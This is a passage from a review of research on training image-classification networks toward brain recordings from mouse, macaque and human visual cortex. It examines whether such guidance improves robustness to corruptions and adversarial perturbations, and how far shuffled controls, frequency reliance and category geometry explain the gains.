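A neural predictor is a network trained on photographs, so it can learn shortcuts too. Suppose a voxel responds with 3 units to every kitchen and 0 to every other room, with or without food. The predictor learns from the earlier collection of 400 rooms, in which most of the food is in kitchens. If it detects only food, its best estimates of the voxel's response are about 2.5 units for a room with food and 0.2 for a room without.

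On new photographs of the same kind, these estimates correlate at 0.76 with the voxel's true response. With a noise ceiling of 36%, their correlation with the recordings would be about 0.46, compared with 0.60 for a perfect predictor. That would look respectable, but the predictor would predict a response of 0.2 units to a kitchen without food, when the voxel's true response is 3. A network trained toward this predictor would learn to rely on food, even though the brain area doesn't.

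Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models predict responses to unfamiliar pictures in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*. The same eight people viewed 284 images, mostly artificial ones such as patterned noise, single words and spiral gratings. Models trained on the original photographs predicted the new responses less accurately, in both early and later visual areas. The recordings contained plenty of signal, so the researchers attribute the drop to the models. Gratings differ much more from the training photographs than a kitchen without food does, so we can't infer from this result how large the error would be for unusual rooms.

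Janini (2025) found a failure closer to the kitchen problem. He compared the human PPA with its counterpart in a network trained without labels, and only the human PPA was sensitive to the structure of a room's surfaces. A model of the PPA can therefore miss the property that makes the area useful for learning layout, although this network was not the kind of neural predictor that Shao and colleagues used.

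Accuracy on ordinary photographs may not reveal such failures. Malhotra and Bowers (2024) argue in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* that a network can predict responses in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex well without being closely aligned with it. *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* describes a more direct test in a monkey. Two models, one built on an adversarially trained network, predicted responses to natural images almost equally well. The researchers then used each model to make images that it predicted would change the activity of particular neurons step by step. The images from the adversarially trained version changed that activity precisely, while those from the other model did so far less precisely.

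*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports a similar difference for models of human fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Only the models built on adversarially trained networks were sensitive to small image changes in a brain-like way. Adversarially trained predictors might therefore provide better guidance, but it would be harder to attribute any gain to the brain data, because some of it could come from the adversarial training.

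Höfling (2026) argues in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that ordinary alignment measures may be enough for choosing a model as a predictive tool, but that claims about similar computation need stronger evidence. Brain-guided training uses the predictor as a tool, so its predictions must be accurate for the pictures that distinguish layout from food, even if it doesn't compute them the way the brain does.

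The usual controls don't rule out a predictor that relies on the presence of food. Shao and colleagues trained one network toward an untrained predictor, to check whether any extra target would help. They trained others toward a trained predictor that received the wrong picture each time, a *shuffled control*. If the network with correctly paired responses does better than these, then information about the particular picture matters. But that information includes whether the picture contains food, so a predictor that relies on food could still pass. A more informative check would be to record brain responses to the same rooms with and without food, and test whether removing the food changes the predictor's estimates more than it changes the recordings.

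## Does training toward animals' early visual cortex do more than add noise?

The first experiments on brain-guided training with animals used recordings from individual nerve cells in the V1 of mice and macaques. The researchers tested whether guided networks classified ordinary pictures more accurately or were more robust to disturbed ones. None of the experiments compared a match set with a mismatch set.

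All four experiments below included a shuffled control, which paired V1 responses with the wrong pictures. The control matters because even a meaningless extra target can keep a network from fitting its training pictures too closely, as adding noise during training can.

### Mouse V1 and noisy pictures

Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, recorded about 8,000 cells at a time while mice on a treadmill viewed greyscale photographs for half a second each. Most of the 5,100 photographs appeared only once, so the responses were very noisy. They therefore fitted a small network, called a neural predictor, to estimate the responses from the photographs and the mouse's pupils and running speed. They used its estimates to calculate how similar V1's responses were for pairs drawn from 5,000 photographs.

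They then trained a ResNet-18 to match these similarities while it learned to classify greyscale versions of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At the highest noise level, the guided network classified about 50% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for an unguided one. The guided network lost only a little accuracy on clean pictures.

The mouse-guided network also had better *adversarial robustness*, the ability to withstand small changes chosen to mislead a network. The smallest change the researchers could find that made the network's answer wrong had a median size of 0.09 for the unguided network and 0.13 for the guided one. The median was 0.11 for a network guided by a shuffled table of similarities, so a meaningless target produced about half of the improvement. When size was measured as the largest change to any single pixel, the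 best adversarially trained network withstood changes about 8.5 times as large as the mouse-guided one did.

### Random targets work almost as well in macaques

In *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019) used existing recordings of 392 V1 cells in three anaesthetised macaques shown 270 natural photographs. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four blocks named after visual areas, to sort CIFAR-100 pictures into 100 classes. For the first 10 of 100 passes through the training pictures, they also trained its V1 block to match the similarities between the monkeys' responses to different photographs. This modestly improved accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but they did not test noisy or adversarial ones.

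For the shuffled control, they reassigned each cell's responses to random pictures, independently of the other cells. Accuracy was almost as high as with the real data. They also measured the share of errors that stayed within the right broad group, such as calling a mouse a hamster. It was 22.8% without guidance and 23.9% with either real or shuffled responses. Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the recordings gave 23.7%, but those with a mean about ten times as high gave 22.6%.

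A short calculation suggests why the mean matters. The loss used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. For two long, unrelated lists with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is roughly

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

With the recordings' values of 0.495 and 0.582, this is about 0.42. Raising the mean to 5 gives about 0.99. A network that matched the target with the higher mean would have nearly the same pattern of features for every picture, which would make classification harder. A network that matched the target with the recordings' mean would have to keep unrelated pictures well apart, which could help it classify them regardless of what V1 encodes about them. Federer and colleagues found that the features of guided networks varied more between pictures. But variation alone can't explain the benefit, because the variation kept growing at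 higher guidance weights while accuracy fell.

### Gains on nine of fourteen corruptions

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, tested *corruption robustness*, the accuracy a network keeps when its pictures are degraded by effects such as noise, blur or fog. They recorded 458 V1 cells in two awake macaques viewing about 24,000 photographs. They then trained a VGG-19, an older and fairly large convolutional network, both to classify greyscale photographs into 200 classes and to predict the cells' responses. For all 100,000 training pictures, these responses were themselves predictions from a model of the cells.

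The researchers first checked whether training one network toward another's responses can transfer robustness. They trained the early layers of one network on corrupted pictures and used that network to generate artificial V1 responses to clean pictures. A second network, trained only on clean pictures and those responses, became almost as robust as the first to most corruptions.

The monkey-guided network did better than the unguided network on 9 of the 14 kinds of corruption, mainly noise, blur and digital distortions, but no better on weather effects as a group. Its average score on corrupted pictures was 118% of the unguided network's, so an unguided accuracy of 20% would typically become 23.6%. With shuffled responses, the average score was 98% of the unguided network's.

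Guidance reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 49.3% to 46.3%, and shuffled responses reduced it to 44.7%. The shuffled network kept about 91% of the unguided network's accuracy on clean pictures and 98% on corrupted ones. The higher percentage on corrupted pictures could mean that a little of the benefit survived shuffling, or it could reflect how hard those pictures are, because two networks that are close to guessing have similar scores.

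### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, used the same recordings as Federer and colleagues. They argued that the earlier loss could not give noisy cells less weight and that it forced a whole layer to resemble a small sample of cells, which responded to only part of the view. They used deep canonical correlation instead.

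Training toward real cortical responses raised CORnet-Z's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 47.4% to 52.3%, compared with 49.5% for the best network in the earlier study. Training with shuffled responses gave an accuracy within 0.4 points of training with the real ones. But the network trained with each image correctly paired with its response was more accurate under attack by the fast gradient sign method, which slightly changes every pixel in the direction that increases the loss.

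This is the clearest sign that correct pairings matter for robustness even when they hardly affect accuracy, though the comparison has several weaknesses. The real responses had a weight of 0.5 in the total loss and the shuffled ones 0.75, because the researchers chose the most accurate version of each. Against stronger attacks, a network trained toward random numbers did better than those trained toward real or shuffled responses. Pirlot and colleagues suspect that mismatched responses interfere with what the network is learning about the pictures. If so, the shuffled control is harmful rather than neutral, and comparing it with real data overstates the value of correct pairings.

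The attack is also weak, because it takes only a single step. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes networks that gained a little resistance to this attack from added noise but failed against one that takes many steps. The improvement in accuracy may not carry over to stronger networks. With guidance, a ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 68.1% to at most 68.6%.

### Why the shuffled controls disagree

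| Study | Measure | No guidance | Real pairings | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Median change needed to mislead the network | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Federer and colleagues | Errors within the right broad group | 22.8% | 23.9% | 23.9% |
| Safarani and colleagues | Score on corrupted pictures, relative to no guidance | 100% | 118% | 98% |
| Pirlot and colleagues | Accuracy on clean pictures | 47.4% | 52.3% | within 0.4 points of real pairings |

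Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Shuffled data did nearly as well as real data on clean pictures in the two CORnet-Z studies, but worse in all three tests with disturbed pictures. Anything that reduces overfitting can improve accuracy on clean pictures. To withstand noise, a network needs features that change little when the picture changes in unimportant ways. Responses paired with the correct pictures contain some information about which differences between pictures V1 largely ignores, and shuffling removes that information.

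The quality of the target matters too. When Li and colleagues used the mouse recordings without the predictor, they did not get the same boost. Similarities from single viewings correlated at only 0.39 with reliable averages, compared with 0.73 for the predictor's. Federer and colleagues had only about 39 cells per recording session, so their target may have been mostly noise. Shuffling such a target changes little, which may be why their real and shuffled data gave such similar results.

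A predictor isn't essential, however, because Safarani and colleagues got a score of 109% with the recordings themselves. The rise to 118% with the predictor doesn't show how much removing noise helped, because the predictor also supplied responses to the pictures the network was learning to classify, while the recordings covered a smaller and different set.

The loss and the shuffling method also differed. Federer and colleagues' shuffle broke up the patterns of activity across cells, while Pirlot and colleagues moved whole responses to other pictures, which kept those patterns. The choice of layer explains less, because all four groups guided early or middle layers, and the two CORnet-Z studies used the same block. But it still affects whether guidance works, since accuracy fell below that of the unguided network when Federer and colleagues applied the V1 target to later blocks.

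### Is brain data necessary?

Even if correct pairings help, the useful information might be available without brain recordings. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) re-examined the mouse experiment in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* and found that the predictor's V1 similarities correlated at 0.83 with similarities calculated directly from the pictures' pixels.

They then replaced the mouse target with a crude rule based on pixel similarity. The target was close to 1 for pairs of pictures with a similarity above 0.8, close to −1 for pairs below −0.8, and zero for all other pairs. Networks trained this way were about as robust to noise and to two kinds of adversarial attack as the mouse-guided ones, and similarly vulnerable to a third. Using the pixel similarities without the thresholds helped less. The mouse data had therefore done more than add noise, but the researchers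 could get much the same benefit from the pictures alone.

One likely explanation is that guidance makes networks rely less on fine detail, where much of the noise is. The pixel-based networks gained most against corruptions that affect fine detail. *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023) proposes that networks learn a preference for coarse patterns from the neural data, and that this partly explains their robustness. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that robust networks prefer levels of detail closer to those of macaque V1 than other networks do.

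Coarse vision may not be the whole explanation. Safarani and colleagues reconstructed pictures from their network's features and compared them with noisy pictures filtered to contain the same mix of coarse and fine detail. The reconstructions had less background noise and sharper edges than the filtered pictures.

Networks with a built-in model of V1 allow a more direct test of the role of noise. Their first layer is a fixed set of filters resembling V1 cells, usually with random noise added to the output. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* reports that the filters gave no adversarial robustness without the noise, and that noise after a layer of random filters helped only marginally. The filters can improve robustness to ordinary corruptions without noise. In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023)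 removed the noise and compared two sets of filters. One had the mix of filter sizes and preferred levels of detail measured in primate V1, and the other covered the same range evenly. The realistic mix made the network about 8% more accurate, in relative terms, than a standard network on corrupted pictures, while the even mix brought no such gain.

These results help interpret the finding that only the "statistics" of V1 matter. Federer and colleagues' random data preserved the mean and variance of the cells' firing rates. Barbulescu and colleagues varied what the cells respond to, a property that shuffled data doesn't preserve.

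### Why V1 is unlikely to help with context

V1 cells respond to simple edges, which are found in both the outline of a cow and the grass beneath it, and a single cell's response doesn't show whether an edge belongs to the animal. Replacing the grass with sand changes the responses across most of the picture, although the label is still "cow".

Pixel similarity, which is linked to V1 similarity, depends mostly on the background when the animal is small. Suppose an animal covers 20% of a picture and has the same contrast as the background. Two pictures with identical backgrounds and unrelated animals then have a pixel similarity of about 0.8, while two with the same animal on unrelated backgrounds have a similarity of about 0.2. If V1 similarities follow the same pattern, a network trained to match them will group pictures by background more than by animal. The effect would be weaker in ordinary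 training because real photographs of grass don't match pixel for pixel, but the training target still wouldn't favor the animal over the background.

A change of surroundings also differs from the disturbances that V1 guidance handles best. Replacing grass with sand changes broad areas of colour and brightness as well as fine texture. A network that ignores fine detail might miss the blades of grass but still use the green of the field. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, blurred surroundings still conveyed context, so coarse information can be enough. The mouse study and Safarani and colleagues' study used greyscale pictures, so their networks could not have learned to rely on green.

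One result might favour V1. Safarani and colleagues compared reconstructions of 70 photographs and found that the monkey-guided network emphasised salient regions more, and these often include the borders of the main object. That could help a network separate a cow from a field. In a kitchen, though, the salient object may be a bowl of fruit, and emphasising it could strengthen the shortcut. They also warn that their analysis shows only a correlation between this emphasis and robustness.

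Li and colleagues expected recordings from areas beyond V1 to improve robustness further. When Federer and colleagues trained CORnet-Z's later blocks toward recordings from V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, its accuracy was lower than the unguided network's. They caution that they may not have found the best weight or duration for this training, and that a different laboratory had processed those recordings.

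## Do higher visual areas and human recordings make networks more robust, and why?

Higher areas such as the inferior temporal (IT) cortex seem like better guides than V1 for training networks to recognise objects in perturbed images. After Federer and colleagues got poor results with IT recordings, other researchers tried larger networks, different alignment losses and human recordings. Like the V1 studies, their experiments tested robustness to adversarial attacks and image corruption, but not to changes in an object's surroundings.

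### Guidance from macaque IT cortex

Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained CORnet-S, a much deeper relative of CORnet-Z, to align its later stages with macaque IT responses. They used centred kernel alignment, the loss that compares tables of similarities between pictures. The monkeys had viewed computer-generated pictures of single objects from ten categories, such as bears, elephants and faces. According to the summary in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), the tuned networks matched IT better, even for monkeys and pictures left out of the training. They also resisted adversarial attacks better and behaved more like people on several tests.

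The attack was very mild, however. It could change each pixel by at most 1/1020 of its full range, a quarter of the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store, so saving the picture in such a file would erase the change. Tests on ImageNet commonly allow 4/255, 16 times as much. The result is evidence that IT guidance improves robustness, but it doesn't show whether the improvement would hold under a stronger attack.

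### Three macaque areas at once

Jain and colleagues asked whether aligning several stages of a network with brain recordings at once would protect it against ordinary corruptions. They trained CORnet-Z on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and aligned its V1, V4 and IT blocks with recordings from the matching areas. The V1 data covered 166 cells and 7,250 pictures. The V4 and IT data covered 88 and 168 recording sites, respectively, and 3,200 pictures.

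They compared three alignment losses. Deep canonical correlation and the contrastive loss work as described earlier. The third, VICReg, has one part that brings the network's and the brain's transformed responses to the same picture closer together, one that keeps each feature varying across pictures, and one that discourages different features from repeating the same information.

The researchers trained each version ten times and compared every run with an unguided network that started from the same random weights. They tested the networks on 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity and corrected for the number of statistical tests.

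| Loss, with all three areas | Corruptions reliably improved | Effect of shuffling the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 4 of 19 (contrast, saturation, fog, frost) | Worse on 9 corruptions and on average |
| Contrastive | 1 of 19 (contrast) | None |
| Deep canonical correlation | 0 of 19 | Much worse on all 19 |

The paper's abstract credits the contrastive loss with two improvements, but the detailed results support only one.

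The results with deep canonical correlation show how a shuffled control can mislead. Correctly paired recordings did not reliably improve on an unguided network, but shuffled recordings made the network much worse. Comparing only the real and shuffled versions would therefore suggest a large benefit from brain data, when most of the difference comes from the harm done by mismatched data. Pirlot and colleagues had suspected that their own control had this problem.

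Shuffling the pairings between pictures and recordings made no difference to the contrastive loss, so its one improvement probably doesn't depend on what the monkeys' brains encoded about each picture. Only VICReg both improved on the unguided network and did worse when the pairings were shuffled, including on contrast, fog and frost. This is the best evidence in the study that the content of the recordings matters.

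Jain and colleagues' results are not strong evidence that guiding three areas is better than guiding one. They made that comparison only with deep canonical correlation, where IT recordings alone did best, with reliable improvements on pixelation and JPEG compression. V1 alone, V4 alone and all three together improved nothing reliably. The counts of 4, 1 and 0 also don't properly rank the losses, because the researchers tested each loss against the unguided network, not against the other losses.

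The test statistics also reflect the consistency of the gains more than their size. For VICReg on contrast, the test statistic of 7.2 over ten pairs of runs means the average gain was about 2.3 times the standard deviation of the gains. A gain of a fraction of a percentage point could produce a statistic that large if it appeared in nearly every run.

All these networks classified only about 45% of clean pictures correctly. Jain and colleagues suggest that Dapello and colleagues succeeded partly because their network was deeper and had learned richer features from ImageNet. They also point to the different loss and the more uniform pictures. But the two studies don't necessarily conflict, because they tested different things, and a network that withstands tiny targeted changes can still fail in fog.

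### Seven areas of the human brain

Shao, Ma and colleagues ran the most systematic experiment with human recordings. They compared seven ResNet-18s, each guided by a different brain area, with four other networks. One had no guidance, one had an untrained predictor, and two had V1 or TO estimates for the wrong pictures.

Their main test was an attack called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every pixel in the direction that increases the network's loss. After each step, it trims the changes so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than a set limit. In one example, with a limit of 1.5% of the pixel range, the unguided network labelled a llama a Komodo lizard with over 99% confidence. A person would see no difference between the altered picture and the original.

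Shao and colleagues found that all seven guided networks were more robust than the four comparison networks, which were about equally vulnerable. Guidance from V1 and V2 helped about equally. V4 helped more, three higher areas (LO, VO and PHC) more still, and TO most of all. Four other kinds of attack gave the same order. One of these, AutoAttack, includes a search that doesn't use gradients, so the guided networks' robustness probably didn't come only from obscuring the gradients that gradient-based attacks need.

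The order also held on CIFAR-100, though the gains were smaller, and when the researchers froze the networks' features and trained a second program to write captions from them. The participant had already viewed the captioning pictures in the scanner, so this tested the features on a new task more than on new material.

It is harder to say how large the gains were. Shao and colleagues divided each network's accuracy under attack by its own accuracy on clean pictures:

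$$\text{robustness score} = \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy on clean pictures}}$$

Shao and colleagues chose this score because they were interested in improvement rather than absolute accuracy, but it can be misleading. Suppose an unguided network gets 80% of clean pictures right and 40% of attacked ones, for a score of 0.50. A guided network that gets 70% and 38.5% right scores 0.55, so it looks more robust even though it makes more errors on both kinds of picture. This could realistically happen, since guidance from monkey V1 lowered the clean accuracy of Safarani and colleagues' network by three points. The scores therefore don't show how many more attacked pictures a network classifies correctly with guidance. Shao and colleagues also didn't include an adversarially trained network in the comparison, which would have given a sense of scale.

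### Does the order reflect the brain or the scanner?

TO's cleaner recordings may explain why it did best. Its average noise ceiling was 43%, compared with 29% to 32% for the other six areas.

Better data doesn't explain the rest of the order as easily. V1 had a slightly higher noise ceiling (31.1%) than LO (29.3%) and PHC (30.0%), but training networks toward LO and PHC improved robustness more. When Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three more participants, the exact order varied between people, but higher areas still helped more than V1 and V2, even in cases where the early areas had higher noise ceilings. Among the higher areas, gains tended to be larger where the data were cleaner.

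So the experiment is better evidence for a difference between early and higher areas than for a steady increase in robustness from one area to the next. TO is also an odd choice for the highest area of the ventral stream. It is sensitive to motion, and researchers often treat it as part of a motion-processing complex, although some studies link it to three-dimensional shape. Shao and colleagues included it because it may overlap the front part of the lateral occipital complex.

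Because fMRI combines early and late responses, the signal that guided the "V1" network may include information sent back from higher areas. This makes the V1 result difficult to compare with results from guidance by single cells in macaque V1.

### Shape, smoothness and weight decay

To find out what else had changed, Shao and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the surface of broccoli. The unguided and control networks mostly classified these pictures by texture. Guided networks chose shape more often, especially those guided by higher areas, although networks guided by V2 chose it less often than those guided by V1.

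These percentages leave out pictures for which a network gave neither the shape label nor the texture label, so they don't measure how well the networks recognised the pictures overall. A network that uses a llama's outline could still depend on the mountains behind it.

Guided networks also had smoother loss surfaces, meaning that their loss changed less abruptly when the picture changed slightly. Smoothness makes adversarial changes harder to find, but ordinary methods such as *weight decay*, which penalises large weights during training, can also produce it. Shao and colleagues therefore trained five more networks without brain data, using different amounts of weight decay to cover a similar range of smoothness.

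Stronger weight decay made the networks smoother and more robust, but they made fewer shape-based decisions than networks guided by higher visual areas. Guidance evidently has an effect that this form of smoothing does not reproduce.

Another comparison, which used a transfer attack, is less convincing. This attack shows the other networks pictures that were altered to fool the unguided one. Guided networks withstood it better than weight-decay networks of similar smoothness. However, such pictures work best on networks with features similar to those of the network they were made to fool, and the weight-decay networks' features were much closer to the unguided network's. The guided networks may have done better mainly because their features differed more from the unguided network's, which would not protect them against an attack aimed at them directly.

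### Does guidance only teach networks to see coarsely?

The preference for coarse patterns that Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues proposed in 2023 might also explain these gains. Adversarial changes often alter fine detail, so a network that relied on broad shapes would be harder to fool.

*Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared two possible explanations for the robustness, reliance on coarse detail and reliance on medium detail. Subramanian and colleagues had reported in 2023 that people recognise objects mainly through a narrow band of medium detail, the "human channel". Noise badly disrupted recognition in this band but had little effect elsewhere. Many blurred pictures keep some of this band, so the benefits earlier credited to coarse detail might have come from medium detail.

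A picture can be described as a sum of light-and-dark waves, and each wave's spatial frequency is the number of cycles that fit across the picture's width. In a picture 224 pixels wide, the human channel runs from 28 to 56 cycles, so each cycle is between 4 and 8 pixels wide.

To measure which frequencies a network relied on, the researchers attacked it and examined the image changes that fooled it. An attack can change an image only by a limited amount, so it should concentrate the change at the frequencies where the network is most sensitive. The researchers calculated the share of each change that fell in each frequency band and compared those shares with robustness across ten networks, seven guided and three controls, all measured relative to the unguided network.

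| Cycles across the picture | Width of one wave | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | More than 64 pixels | 0.87 |
| 7–14 | 16–32 pixels | −0.67 |
| 28–56 (human channel) | 4–8 pixels | 0.98 |
| 56–112 | 2–4 pixels | −0.81 |

A correlation of 0.98 means that ranking the networks by their reliance on the human channel gives almost the same order as ranking them by robustness. This doesn't show that the reliance causes the robustness, because training toward higher brain areas could increase both separately. The shares also add up to 100%, so a network that relies less on one band must rely more on others. A simple preference for coarse over fine detail doesn't explain the correlation either, because the band from 7 to 14 cycles is coarser than the human channel but has a negative correlation with robustness.

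### Imposing the frequencies directly

If reliance on a frequency band causes robustness, then training a network to rely on that band should make it more robust, even without brain data. The researchers trained networks this way using *phase scrambling*, which randomly shifts the waves in a picture so that they no longer line up into edges and objects, but leaves the strength of each wave unchanged. They scrambled every frequency outside a chosen band, so that only that band still showed the object.

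They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with scrambled ones and trained a ResNet-18 from scratch, five times for each condition. They also ran the reverse test, scrambling only the band of interest. All the test pictures were ordinary photographs with adversarial changes.

| Training pictures | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Only the human channel intact | Lower, and lower still with more scrambled pictures |
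| Only low frequencies intact (three versions) | About the same or slightly higher |
| Some with the human channel intact, others with the lowest frequencies intact | Lower |
| Only the human channel scrambled | Lower |
| Only the lowest frequencies scrambled | Lower still |

Training that favoured the human channel made the networks rely on it more, as intended, but also made them easier to fool. This is good evidence against the explanation that the correlation of 0.98 seemed to support.

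The evidence on low frequencies is more mixed. Shao, Ren and colleagues trained another set of low-frequency networks in much the same way as the brain-guided ones, to compare the two approaches fairly. One version, which kept only the lowest frequencies in 80% of the pictures, shifted reliance toward low frequencies about twice as far as brain guidance did, but was no more robust than any of the seven guided networks. Another, which used a mixture of masks based on different amounts of blur, shifted reliance up to four times as far and was as robust as the network guided by LO.

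Coarse vision can't be the whole explanation. A shift toward low frequencies up to four times as large didn't produce a larger gain than the best brain guidance, and the LO-guided network had achieved the same robustness with hardly any shift. "Modest" is perhaps a little harsh for a method that matched LO guidance without any recordings, since LO was a better guide than V1, V2 or V4 in the original experiment. For someone who only wants a more robust network, altering the training pictures may be as useful as guidance from early visual areas, and it is much cheaper.

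These tests have some gaps. The condition that combined the two bands never kept both intact in the same altered picture, so the network couldn't learn from those pictures to use the bands together. The researchers tested the human channel only in networks trained from scratch, while the brain-guided networks had started from pretrained weights. The brain's preference for certain frequencies may also depend on how its cells are connected, and altering the training pictures wouldn't reproduce those connections.

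Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues made a network more robust by putting a fixed blurring layer at the front. But the layer also changes the gradients that attacks use, so it is hard to know whether the network learned better features or only became harder to attack with gradients.

### Where to look and what to look for

Shao, Ren and colleagues suggest that favouring a frequency band teaches a network which frequencies to use, but not which features within them. The medium-detail band contains the curve of a cow's back, clumps of grass and patches of hide, and a network that concentrates on the band can use any of them. Training on brain responses might lead a network to favour some of these features over others, and its preference for certain frequencies would then be a by-product.

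They checked this using 1,000 photographs, comparing how differently the networks responded to pairs of them with how differently one participant's brain did. Networks trained to favour certain frequencies were hardly more similar to V1, V4 or TO than an ordinary network was, except for a small increase for V1 and V4 with the stronger mixture of masks. Brain-guided networks were much more similar to all three areas.

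The result fits the suggestion, but the guided networks were almost certain to match that participant's responses better, because they had learned from them. The comparison does show that a network can have nearly the same frequency profile as a guided one without organising pictures in the same way. The network trained on both bands came closest to the guided profile but was no more brain-like than the ordinary network.

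### A geometric explanation

The researchers favour an alternative explanation based on how a network arranges categories. Each picture gives a list of features, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The points for all the cow pictures form a cloud, called the category's *manifold*. Recognition is easy if the clouds are compact and a flat boundary can separate them.

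An example with a single feature shows why this might help. Suppose the feature's value ranges from 3 to 7 for cows and from −2 to 2 for camels, and the network classifies an image as a cow when the value is above 2.5. An attack that lowers the value by 1 will turn a cow at 3 into a camel. If the ranges have the same centres but are half as wide, cows run from 4 to 6 and camels from −1 to 1. The nearest cow is now 1.5 from the boundary, so the same attack doesn't cause any cow to be misclassified.

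Compactness isn't enough by itself, because an attack might move the feature further in one network than in another. The network also needs the kind of smoothness that Shao, Ma and colleagues measured. The explanation doesn't require any particular feature to be robust. Features that stay stable across pictures of the same object and differ between objects tend to separate the clouds, and coarse shape is often such a feature. Greater reliance on shape or on certain frequencies could be a result of better separation rather than its cause.

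*Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a version of the seven-area study revised in May 2025, reports that category manifolds become smaller and easier to separate along the human ventral stream. Guided networks inherited these properties, and how strongly they did so predicted their gains in robustness.

That is again a correlation, and a near-perfect correlation failed as an explanation in the frequency study. The more important result comes from an intervention in which the researchers guided networks using only the manifolds, not the full brain responses. Higher areas again helped more than lower ones. The researchers describe this as a qualitative reproduction, meaning the pattern returned but the gains may have been smaller.

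The geometric explanation has better support than the frequency one because imposing the proposed cause reproduced the effect, but it is far from settled. The same group ran the guidance, frequency and manifold experiments, and the frequency study used the same 50 classes and small architecture as the original. Shao, Ren and colleagues say it is not yet known which geometric changes matter.

The result also raises a question that Attias and colleagues raised about mouse V1, which is whether the training target needs to come from a brain. If a network is robust because its categories are compact and separable, any target with those properties might work. Researchers could build one from the labels alone, by training the network to place pictures with the same label close together and pictures with different labels far apart. A fair test would match this target to the brain's manifolds in size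 and separation, and check whether the recordings still add any robustness.

### Are robust networks more like the brain?

Another way to examine the connection is to measure how brain-like robust networks are. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compares a large set of networks with responses in primate visual cortex. Among its measures of how well networks cope with altered or unfamiliar pictures, only adversarial robustness predicted how accurately a network accounted for responses to naturalistic images, while standard measures of out-of-distribution recognition were not reliable indicators. Resistance to tiny changes thus seems to be linked to brain activity in a way that other kinds of robustness may not be.

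But *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* reports that nine adversarially trained networks were slightly less similar to macaque V4 and IT than other networks were, with an average similarity of 0.27. Their similarity to each other was 0.69. The two papers may disagree because they measure similarity differently. A network could contain the information needed to predict a cell's response but use other information to choose a label. The nine networks seem to have reached a common solution that differs from the brain's, so a network doesn't have to resemble the brain in this respect to resist adversarial changes.

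It isn't clear that brain cells are especially robust. *Adversarially-trained artificial neurons are more robust than biological neurons* (2022) measured how much small, targeted changes to pictures altered the responses at sites in macaque IT cortex. Units in adversarially trained networks were less sensitive to such changes than the IT sites were. The measurement is a lower bound on the IT sites' sensitivity, because a better search might find changes that affect them more.

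This makes it harder to explain the robustness of human vision in terms of individual cells. That robustness may depend on the pattern of activity across many cells, as the geometric account proposes, or on later processing. An alignment loss that trains a network to copy IT responses one cell at a time could also copy the cells' sensitivity, whereas a loss that compares whole patterns might capture what separates the categories.

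## Does brain guidance reduce reliance on contextual cues in particular?

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a network harder to fool with small changes to a picture but more dependent on the background. A brain-guided network that withstands noise and attacks may therefore still fail to recognize a cow on a beach. The only direct test of brain guidance against contextual shortcuts seems to be the room study by Lin and colleagues, which is small.

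### Why resisting attacks can favour the background

Suppose a network scores a picture by adding weighted evidence from the animal and the background, and each has a value of 1 in a picture of a cow on grass. A rule that uses only the animal, with a weight of 1, gives this picture a score of 1, and so does a rule that gives the animal and the background a weight of 0.5 each.

An attacker now changes the two values to lower the score. If the total change, measured as a straight-line distance, is limited to 0.5, the second rule is safer because the attacker must divide the change between two values. If the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can change both by the full 0.5, and dividing the weight gives no protection. Dividing the weight does help under this limit if the background signal is three times as strong, because a third of the weight then gives the same evidence.

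| Rule | Largest drop, limit on total change | Largest drop, limit on each value | Score for a cow on sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Animal and background equally | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| The same, with a background signal three times as strong | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0 |

The last column assumes that sand reverses the background signal. The rules that best withstand the attacks are no use for classifying a cow on sand.

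Moayeri and colleagues proved a general version of this for linear regression. Training against an attacker minimises

$$c_2\sigma^2 + \left(c_1\sigma + \epsilon\,\lVert\theta\rVert_q\right)^2$$

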